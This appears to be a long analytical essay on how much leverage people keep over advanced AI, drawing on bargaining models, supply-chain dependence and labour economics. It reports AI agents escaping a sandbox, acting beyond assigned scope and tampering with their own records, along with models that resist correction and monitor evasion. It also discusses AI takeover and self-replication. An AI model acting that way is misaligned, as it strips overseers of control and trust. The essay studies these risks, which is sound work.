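- *γ* (gamma) is the cost people could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce with all the resources.
- *x_h* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

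AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so people can match their old standard of living with less. Mohseni calculates people's wellbeing as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so they are as well off as before when sx = 1. The share they need for this, x_h, is therefore 1/s. If AI makes their resources five times as productive, they need a fifth of the total.

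Suppose the AI could produce 100 with all the resources and people's full cooperation. If it leaves people their fifth, it produces 80. At θ = 0.7 it would make only 70 without them, so it can gain by accepting the deal. At θ = 0.9 it would make 90 alone, so it refuses. But if people could then inflict a loss of 15, refusing would leave it with 75, and the deal looks good again. In general, an AI without care for people will accept a deal that leaves them above the baseline only if

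1 − θ + γ > x_h

The left side is people's total leverage. At s = 5, it has to exceed 0.20:

| Independence θ | Cost people can impose γ | Leverage 1 − θ + γ | Is a good enough deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

(The table assumes that a fifth of the resources is also enough to keep people working productively.)

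The AI's dependence on people and their power to harm it add together, so the claim that people are safe only if they have both is too strong. If people could do the AI enough damage, they could hold it to a decent bargain even if it did not need them at all. Mohseni would not call this mutualism, since the AI would be better off if people did not exist, but people would still be above the baseline.

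The same calculation shows that people could lose a good bargain while AI still has some reason to deal with them. If an AI would lose 5% of its productivity without people, and another 10% of its potential output in a conflict, that reason is too weak to secure people a fifth of the resources. The argument that discipline lapses when AI needs nothing from people and can overpower them with little loss therefore describes an extreme case. In Mohseni's model, people can fall below the baseline well before that point.

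The AI's capability affects the condition only through γ. A system that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from cooperating, but it could also produce ten times as much alone, so these effects cancel out. If people could destroy output worth 20, γ is 0.2 for an AI that could produce 100 and 0.02 for one that could produce 1,000. To keep γ constant, people's power to harm AI would have to grow as fast as the AI's output. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, an approach that might scale. Using it would hurt AIs badly but leave most ordinary computing intact.

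### Being needed does not guarantee a good price

The condition shows whether a good deal is possible, but the parties may settle on a worse one. The haulage firm in the earlier example would have paid its mechanic up to $6,000 a week to keep her, but she would have stayed for anything above $1,000. If the firm were the tougher bargainer, it might offer her $1,001.

Mohseni's second proposition applies this to AI. In it, the AI's bargaining power represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer. As that power approaches its maximum, the AI gives people only what they would have if bargaining failed or the minimum that keeps them working productively, whichever is larger.

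In another example with s = 5, people would lose half their pre-AI wellbeing if bargaining broke down, and 5% of the resources is enough to keep them productive. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them about 7.6% of the resources, which would leave them half as well off as before AI. They would accept because refusing would leave them no better off. The AI would give them the same share even if it could produce nothing without them.

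Competition between AIs could help people. If two AIs each sought people's exclusive cooperation, they would bid against each other until people received the full value of that cooperation. But that value is 1 − θ, which disappears as AI becomes independent, and copies of one model might not bid against each other. People can also weaken their own position if groups that offer the same thing undercut one another instead of uniting.

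To see how often bargaining power matters, Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of parameters. In about 62% of them, a deal that beat both sides' baselines was possible even if the AI didn't care about people, but the parties reached one in only about 37%. These figures reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. They do suggest that we shouldn't expect good terms just because an AI still needs people.

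### How much an independent AI would have to care

If the AI needs nothing from people and they cannot hurt it, θ is 1 and γ is 0. An AI that doesn't care about people then loses by leaving them anything. Any share they receive must come from the AI's *alignment*, which Mohseni measures by α (alpha), the weight the AI puts on people's wellbeing. The AI puts the remaining weight, 1 − α, on its own goal.

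Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h, where κ (kappa) is the amount of its goal it can achieve with one unit of resources. In return, people get their pre-AI wellbeing, which is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, on Mohseni's scale. The AI will do this willingly only if the benefit to people, weighted by α, exceeds the cost to its own goal, weighted by 1 − α. His third proposition therefore puts the required alignment at no less than

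κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

With s = 5, an AI of capability κ = 10 gives up 2 units of its goal, and α must be at least 0.76. At κ = 100, it gives up 20 units, and α must be at least 0.97. These minimums apply to any bargaining process. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it keeps giving up resources only while the next bit does more weighted good in human hands than in its own. In that case, α must be at least about 0.84 at κ = 10 and 0.98 at κ = 100.

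For α to rise from 0.76 to 0.97, the weight on people relative to the AI's own goal has to rise tenfold, from about 3 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The values of α depend, as Mohseni points out, on the units used to measure human wellbeing and the AI's goal, so nobody could test a real system for an alignment of 0.97. The result concerns the direction of change. As κ grows, with everything else fixed, the AI has to come ever closer to caring only about people.

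That conclusion depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources must grow without limit, compared with what the same unit is worth to people at their baseline. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible could fit this description, because better technology gets more paperclips out of each tonne of steel.

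The premise fails if people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's capability grows. Suppose κ rises from 10 to 100 while s rises from 5 to 50. People then need only 2% of the resources instead of 20%. The AI still gives up 2 units by leaving them that share, so the minimum α stays at 0.76. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the required amounts only so far, while an open-ended goal can absorb any quantity.

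### Would an AI that needs nothing from people bother to harm them?

Barnett (2024), in the discussion below his post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that people may be fairly safe even after their labour has lost its economic importance. Harming them would become easier, because they could no longer retaliate effectively, but also less useful, because they would no longer be an obstacle. He compares their position to that of hunter-gatherers today, who rarely threaten your personal goals. If hunter-gatherers ran the major governments, you might have reason to fight them, but since they don't, you can ignore them.

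An AI would not necessarily attack people as soon as it safely could. Many motives for attacking them come from the threat they pose to its plans, and that threat would fade as they lost influence.

But people can be harmless and still own something valuable. Barnett raises this worry himself, noting that we kill wild animals by clearing forests, usually without meaning to harm them. He gives three reasons to expect better treatment for people. They can negotiate and form agreements even if they contribute little to output. AIs might protect weaker agents because newer AIs will one day surpass them too. And people might keep up by enhancing themselves or uploading their minds to computers.

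None of these seems secure. People can negotiate, but that is little help if they have nothing the other side wants. Enhancement might preserve some people's leverage, but unenhanced people would still depend on others' goodwill. The idea that AIs would protect the weak for their own future safety is more promising, but it requires AIs to treat people and outdated AIs as members of the same group.

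A critic in the same discussion objects that all the AIs might gain by agreeing to take what people own. Negotiation could avoid a war, but the result would resemble extortion, and the terms would get worse as people had less to offer. Barnett answers that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth, and that they could at least expect a comfortable retirement. He acknowledges that he has not fully defended this.

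Growth makes a comfortable retirement cheap to provide, but AIs that don't care about people have no reason to provide it. In the earlier example of an economy that grows tenfold, growth alone doesn't make the AIs leave people 200 units rather than 20.

Mohseni accepts Barnett's central point. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, failed bargaining leaves them at their baseline. Mutualism has ended, because neither side gains from the other, but nobody is worse off. People end up worse off only if the AI wants the things they use. It could get those things without a war, by lawfully outbidding people for them, and an AI with insatiable goals would have a reason to do so.

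Both accept that an AI could safely ignore people if it had no use for their resources, but they disagree about whether it would have a use for them. Suppose an AI wants to prove a fixed list of theorems and can do so with half the world's resources. It loses nothing by leaving the other half alone, so the slightest care for people would be enough to protect them. But if an AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, any land or electricity it leaves to people reduces the number of digits it can calculate.

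Mohseni also reran his calculations for an intermediate case, in which AIs still want every unit of resources but do not want it more as they become more capable. None of the combinations then needed an α of 0.9 or more. Where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could impose large losses on people, the median α required was about 0.51, compared with 0.98 for insatiable goals. Dropping the assumption of insatiable goals therefore makes the problem much easier, but some alignment is usually still necessary.

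A goal that sounds limited may still lead an AI to keep taking resources. The theorem-prover might take extra land to guard against power cuts, or extra computers to recheck its proofs. How much it took would depend on how much certainty its goal required and whether it gave any weight to the people it displaced.

Besides resources, people may value the ability to correct an AI. Even a modest AI would rather not give them this, because correction might replace its goal. Mohseni shows that people then stay above their baseline only if the AI cares enough to accept correction. The required care does not grow with capability, but it does grow with the chance that people would use their control to change the AI. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for people who would settle for ample resources than for people who also want a say in what happens.

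Even if most AIs had modest goals, the greedier ones might spread faster. Mohseni considers a population in which aligned AIs leave people 20% of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch 30% of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half of what those AIs hold, the expected penalty is 15%. This is less than the 20% an aligned AI gives away, so the misaligned AIs take over. Catching 50% would raise the penalty to 25% and stop them. The result depends on AIs multiplying according to the resources they keep, but at present developers decide which models to copy, and they could go on choosing the more generous ones.

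Neither Barnett nor Mohseni has evidence about the goals of AI systems that do not exist yet. Still, people would be unwise to rely on AIs having limited goals without deliberately building in those limits and checking them, since Barnett's reassurance fails if even a few powerful AIs have a use for everything.

### What the model assumes

The proofs of Mohseni's three propositions take only a few lines of algebra each, so the doubts are mostly about what he puts in:

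- He assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. New tasks that need people might keep appearing, in which case θ need not reach 1.
- He assumes that more capable AI bargains harder and can cost people more if bargaining fails, and that people's power to harm it does not keep pace.
- Resources are a fixed total, and whatever people use is lost to the AI. This is realistic for land, but less so for software or ideas, which both could use at once.
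- People's contribution is all or nothing. If their share falls below the minimum that keeps them productive, the AI loses the whole benefit of their cooperation at once. Real economies would probably decline more gradually.
- In these three results, people act as one party and so does the AI. An average can hide a small group of people who do very well and a majority who fall below the baseline.

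Which bargains a person finds acceptable also depends on their baseline. Someone who thinks people deserve an equal share of the gains from AI would object to many bargains that pass Mohseni's test, while someone who cares only about avoiding violence might accept many that fail it.

The three propositions also contain no courts, contracts or police. Mohseni introduces these afterwards as institutions that can make the AI lose more from conflict and so raise γ. He adds that if laws still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage, another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself would have to enforce them. The propositions therefore describe how an AI's incentives change and how badly people might do in the resulting bargain, but do not show that the AI would break the law.

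Mohseni recommends tracking both what AI systems can do and how much of the labour, chips and power they use still requires people. An AI that passes every professional exam might still have a low θ because it could not keep a power station running, while a less impressive system might need very little from people.

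## What do AI systems still need from people?

At the end of 2026, AI systems could not last long without people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, proposes a strict test of independence. AIs would pass if they could keep themselves running and go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She thinks they clearly lack the abilities this would take. In another post there, she writes that removing the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%, because the machines would sit idle. If so, Mohseni's θ, the share of its productivity that AI would keep without people, is close to zero.

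We can't tell from that figure which people could use their leverage or how long they will have it. The answers differ for each thing AI needs.

### Chips

A *chokepoint* is an input that an agent needs and can get from only one supplier or one united group of suppliers. The tightest chokepoints are in chipmaking. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print their finest features.

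Much of what chipmakers know exists only in their employees' heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as the exact settings that prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover the rest by trial and error. Chipmakers and their staff could slow the training by withholding what they know, but they could do little about an AI that had a factory in which to learn by experiment.

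Installed chips can run for years, so withholding new ones would limit AI's growth long before it limited its operation.

### Power, buildings and repairs

Cutting the electricity works much faster, since a data centre stops once its backup runs out. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts power generation, grid connections and cooling as AI infrastructure, along with data centres. People build and repair all of it. Lee adds the people who climb telephone poles to replace cables, or who work at a particular mine in Chile because that is where the ore is.

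General-purpose robots could end this need, but they are at an early stage. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months. Most of these robots could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing.

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Robots also need reducers, precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the current supply would cap output at about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10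 million. These estimates exclude robots that build other robots, which would speed up production later.

The number of robots in use depends on how long they last as well as how many are made. If factories make 5 million a year and each lasts four years, the fleet levels off at 20 million. If each lasts six months, it never exceeds 2.5 million. This is why Lee emphasizes durability and cheap repair. He also thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones. Cotra suspects that robots mostly lack good enough software, which may improve faster than hardware. Some evidence supports her view. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with only simple grippers.

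### Research and engineering

AI has advanced furthest in replacing the people who develop it. METR's best-known measure of this is the *50% time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. The model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. For the best models in early 2025, this was about 110 minutes.

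In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

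A model with a one-week horizon cannot necessarily do an employee's job for a week. Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is far from reliable. The estimates are also noisy. METR's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences METR itself identified between its earlier tasks and real work: a computer can score them all, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

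OpenAI's figures for its own research are much lower. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These figures come from the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Because the agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is under four hours, less than a tenth of METR's working week. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the latest models.

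Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real workplaces are messier than benchmarks, and that the gap between the two is growing. But the workplace data has its own bias. OpenAI warns that its staff may change which tasks they delegate as the agents improve. If they delegate harder ones, the success rate will understate the agents' progress.

Anthropic reports faster change. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic or OpenAI, cite both figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

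METR checked Anthropic's progress from inside the company, with about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

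Outsiders can't check that guess properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

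The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress had only doubled. The employees may overestimate how much the model helps, or progress may be limited by something other than their labour, such as computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck serious enough to prevent further gains.

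A company can double its speed with AI and still need its researchers. Cotra imagines removing all human researchers from AI development and leaving teams of AI agents to carry on. She thinks the agents would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she would not be shocked if they could already keep going slowly.

AI research could stop needing people within a few years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. Chan and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that progress would then speed up, because each improvement in AI would add more research capacity than the next improvement required. They could not settle whether experiments would need ever more computing power. If experiments do, chipmakers will keep their leverage over an AI that no longer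 needs human researchers.

AI development also relies on people who label data and judge models' answers. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) attributes most of the labour behind AI to such workers, many of whom do tiny, poorly paid tasks through online platforms. Together they could cause serious delays, but each has almost no leverage because companies can easily replace individual workers. *No Last Mile* (2026) argues from a deliberately simple economic model that this work will never disappear, because the world changes and someone has to keep checking AI against it. That shows a lasting need for checking, but people will keep doing it only if AI remains worse at it. In mathematics and coding, models already learn by attempting problems and having their results checked automatically.

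### Money and legal standing

The money for chips and power currently comes from human customers and investors. OpenAI's own research is expensive. In October, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at the prices outside customers pay.

AI agents can already earn some money. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses without a human decision-maker. Petersson is a founder describing his own field, though, and in January Cotra had said that Claude Opus 4.5 could not run a vending machine profitably. The businesses Petersson describes also hire people. AIs need income from people mainly because people own the mines, factories and power stations, so that need would largely end if AIs ran those themselves.

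American and European law does not let an AI own property or make a contract in its own name. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract that no person has read, but the contract binds the person or company using the software. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a founder could set up a company that follows a program's instructions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members, though other lawyers dispute this. An AI could also find a person willing to sign for it. It needs legal standing only while its banks and suppliers care whether a court would uphold their agreements.

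RepliBench (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separately tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of five models succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably, though newer models would probably do better. But even a model that escaped its developer by copying itself to another company's data centre would still need the people who keep that data centre running.

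### When could AI run its own supply chain?

Cotra thinks a fully self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not by 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast on the history of robots, such as the sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years ago but still haven't. He expects companies to keep using specialised machines for 95 to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Cotra expects that much more intelligent AI will solve the physical problems faster than past engineers did, perhaps with small biological machines instead of humanoids. Their forecasts depend largely on whether greater intelligence can speed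 up building and testing. Past experience favours Lee's view, but it comes from a period when people did nearly all the engineering.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and Lee does not disagree. Nobody seems to have made a careful count. Both think AI could manage with fewer people long before it could manage with none, for instance by directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests thousands might eventually be enough, while Lee expects it to take far more.

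The number of people AI needs matters because AI requires only the cooperation of enough people to do the work, not humanity's consent. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to coerce or bribe. Cotra points out that if AI needed only a few hundred people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could keep it going against everyone else's wishes.

### Pauses and unauthorised actions

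Developers withheld what their models needed several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it paused again after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed on 1 October after 11 days (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). It also shelved a planned release over safety concerns.

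These pauses show that a company's managers could still stop its most capable models without resistance. They are weaker evidence that anyone outside the company could force a pause, since no customer, supplier or court made OpenAI act.

They also came after the models had misbehaved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on people for everything, because they ran on computers their developer could switch off. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents nevertheless worked together outside their assigned scope and tried to tamper with their own records. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions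 from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Unlike the baron, who wanted next year's tolls, these agents may have had no future income to protect. They may also have expected nobody to notice, or not cared whether they were switched off. The incidents don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that although people could stop an AI in 2026, they could not count on deterring it.

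### The rising cost of withholding

As people come to rely on AI, they may hesitate to use even their power to stop it. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, according to iXBT. The respondents are enthusiasts answering a hypothetical question, and they might choose differently if they had to name the colleagues. Still, they were willing to give up a lot to keep the agents.

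Agents at OpenAI recently did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. If the agents stopped for 11 days, each researcher would lose about 63 days of agent work, compared with 5.5 at the earlier rate. An agent's day of work may be worth much less than a person's.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule its operations. In the first month, it could go back to its human schedulers overnight. Five years later, they have retired, the hospital treats twice as many patients, and switching off the AI would mean cancelling half its operations. The AI still needs the hospital's money and electricity as much as before, but the hospital's alternative to using it is now much worse, so its threat to stop is less believable. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar loss in AI development, where people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to notice and fix problems.

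If another developer's AI could take over the scheduling, the hospital could drop a misbehaving model with little disruption, however much it relied on AI in general. Switching would not help if the fault affected every available model, or if the only safe response were to stop using all of them.

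## Would AI keep trading with people once it is better at every task?

People supply AI with chips, power and repairs partly because they are still better at that work. Salib and Goldstein dispute that AI would stop trading with people once it could do everything better itself. Their case for giving AIs contract rights depends on continued trade, because those rights protect people only while both sides can gain from it.

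They expect AI to become more efficient than people at every task it values, though that might take longer than many expect, partly because training data for some tasks is hard to get. But they argue that trade could continue afterwards.

### Hiring someone who is worse at the job

In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. The $500 is Alice's *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative she would give up by doing the job herself. Whoever has the lower opportunity cost has the *comparative advantage* in a job, even if they are worse at it.

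Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than people both at finding primes and at maintaining its own servers. But steering a maintenance robot uses computing power that it could use to find primes. So it hires people to maintain the servers and gives them in return something it can make easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

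Alice needs Betty because there is only one Alice. Suppose Alice could hire a perfect copy of herself for $40 an hour. The copy would finish the tax return in half an hour for $20, so Betty could charge no more than $20 for the same job. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to an essay discussed below, objects that the theory of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in cases very different from those it was made for. The assumption that matters most here seems to be that the supply of workers is fixed.

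Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs could copy themselves, so they would be short not of time but of whatever the copies run on, probably chips or electricity. Trade could then last however capable AI became, on two conditions. The AI would have to be short of something that people use little of while they live and work, and an extra unit of it would have to remain very valuable to the AI. An AI that seeks prime numbers easily meets the second condition, because there is always another prime to find.

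Whether AI would keep trading with people depends partly on what it is short of. People can live without AI chips, so an AI short of chips can save chips by hiring people and paying them in electricity. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* likewise argues that time limits people while computing power limits AI, and that this difference keeps people in work. But people need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

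They draw on an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In an example from Smith's 2026 repost, an AI could use a certain amount of computing to give a patient a one-hour appointment worth $1,000, while an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. The same computing could do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

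The most the doctor can charge depends on that $2,000. Suppose the world builds so many chips that the best remaining use of that amount of computing is worth only $300. Twelve minutes with the AI would then cost $60 and do the patient as much good as an hour with the doctor, so the doctor could charge at most $60 an hour.

Smith replies that more computing makes society richer, and that a richer society wants more from AI, so AI's opportunity cost rises without limit. This doesn't necessarily follow. *We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models an economy in which computing can do all valuable work. When a shortage of computing limits automation, the value of an extra unit falls as computing accumulates, and levels off above zero. Smith is right that AI will always have an opportunity cost, but it could be small.

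### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced most of them. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million during the First World War to about 3 million by 1960. According to Smith, the main problem was that horses took up urban land and people's time, both of which were worth more in other uses once motor vehicles existed. Smith thinks the price of feed mattered less because calories were getting cheaper.

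Smith accepts that something similar could happen to people. If energy were the only limit on computing, the owners of AI might bid up energy prices until most people could not afford fuel or even food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

Land could become just as contested. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. In a sunny place, solar panels and batteries on that much land could power ten or more high-end AI chips around the clock.

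Smith doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be limiting the supply of computing, and people don't need it to live. This is a good argument about the near future, but Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that chips and chip factories are reproducible, whereas land, minerals and sunlight are in fixed supply. They expect chips to be a bottleneck in the short term and think that matter or energy may be the ultimate one. If so, the chip shortage will protect people's jobs only temporarily, and will be followed by a permanent shortage of resources they need for food.

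People have land and votes, which horses did not. Smith expects most governments to stop AI from taking energy that people need to survive, and in the repost he recommends some legal limit on data centres. Such a limit would also help wages by keeping computing scarce. But it would restrain AI only while somebody could enforce it, so it cannot replace the leverage people would lose. Smith's argument also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that AI might one day demand to own its means of production.

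### What the remaining jobs would pay

Comparative advantage implies that some human work stays valuable, but *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

Korinek and Suh model how automation affects wages. They divide all work into small tasks and suppose that machines become able to do them in order, from easiest to hardest. In their model, wages rise at first, because the economy becomes more productive and people are still needed for the remaining tasks. Later, workers crowd into so few tasks that their pay falls.

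In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. They reach their lowest point when machines can do 91% of tasks, even though only people can do the rest. From then on, a worker earns the same as a machine that does the same amount of work.

Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages change as automation advances. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages still collapse, but they begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

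Fixed resources make the outlook for wages worse. If land and minerals earn a tenth of all income and machines can do every task, their formula implies that a thousandfold increase in the number of machines roughly halves the wage, because workers and machines share the same land. With a fixed resource in the model, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if some tasks can never be automated.

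Restrepo finds that once computing can do all the work that growth depends on, nobody's pay can exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. Some jobs may stay entirely human, but they would pay even less than that, because otherwise it would be worth automating them.

Suppose that replacing a bookkeeper for a year takes 10,000 hours of chip time at $3 an hour. The computing costs $30,000, so no employer will pay her more than that for equally good work. If better software then does the job in 100 hours, that limit drops to $300. If her food, rent and power cost $12,000 a year, she can no longer live on her wages once the limit falls below that amount. Counting the opportunity cost of the chips doesn't raise the limit, because the $3 market price already reflects what other users would pay for them. She may not even get the $300, since supervising her could cost an employer more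 than she saves.

Her position may be better than this suggests, because cheap computing would also make many goods cheaper. Restrepo shows that if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, society could produce more by having some workers return to the old methods in a zone without AI.

But a zone without AI needs land. If a tenant farmer makes $20,000 a year from a field and a data centre would pay $50,000 a year to use it, she loses the field. If she owned it, she could collect the $50,000 and stop working. Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee does not hold when other inputs are scarce, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Even where it holds, it covers only the total wage bill, so individual workers could still lose a great deal.

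Scientific progress could also help the bookkeeper. If better technology raised the value of an hour of chip time from $3 to $30, her ceiling would rise from $300 to $3,000. Korinek and Suh find that automating research raises wages along with the returns to everything else. Her ceiling falls as AI needs less computing to replace her and rises as each unit of computing becomes more productive, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

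The pace of the fall is also uncertain. Restrepo expects total wages to rise smoothly if a shortage of computing power limits automation. If computing power is plentiful and software limits automation instead, workers could lose much of their pay as soon as a program can do the last of their tasks.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of total income goes to zero even if wages rise, because computing power keeps growing faster than the human population. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so eight billion people together perform fewer than 10<sup>28</sup>. If the world's computers reached 10<sup>30</sup>, human work would account for less than 1% of output. Restrepo puts their present capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup>, a billionth of that.

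In Mohseni's model, this share is also roughly what the economy would lose if everybody stopped working, so it measures how much production still depends on human labour. That dependence could stop protecting people long before it reached zero. In his example, a dependence of 10% was not enough by itself to protect them.

### Work that people want from people

Some customers may always want a human singer, priest or carer, however good the AI alternative is. According to Mohseni, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI.

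Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for most of what people now value in a human touch. He asks whether you would refuse a far better AI diagnosis for your sick child because no human had made it. Few parents would, so his argument is persuasive for medicine. It is less persuasive for a wedding or a live concert, where much of what the customer pays for is the presence of a particular person.

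A society could also reserve certain jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Output would be lower than under full automation. As with Smith's limit on data centres, someone would have to enforce the reservation against employers who preferred a cheaper machine.

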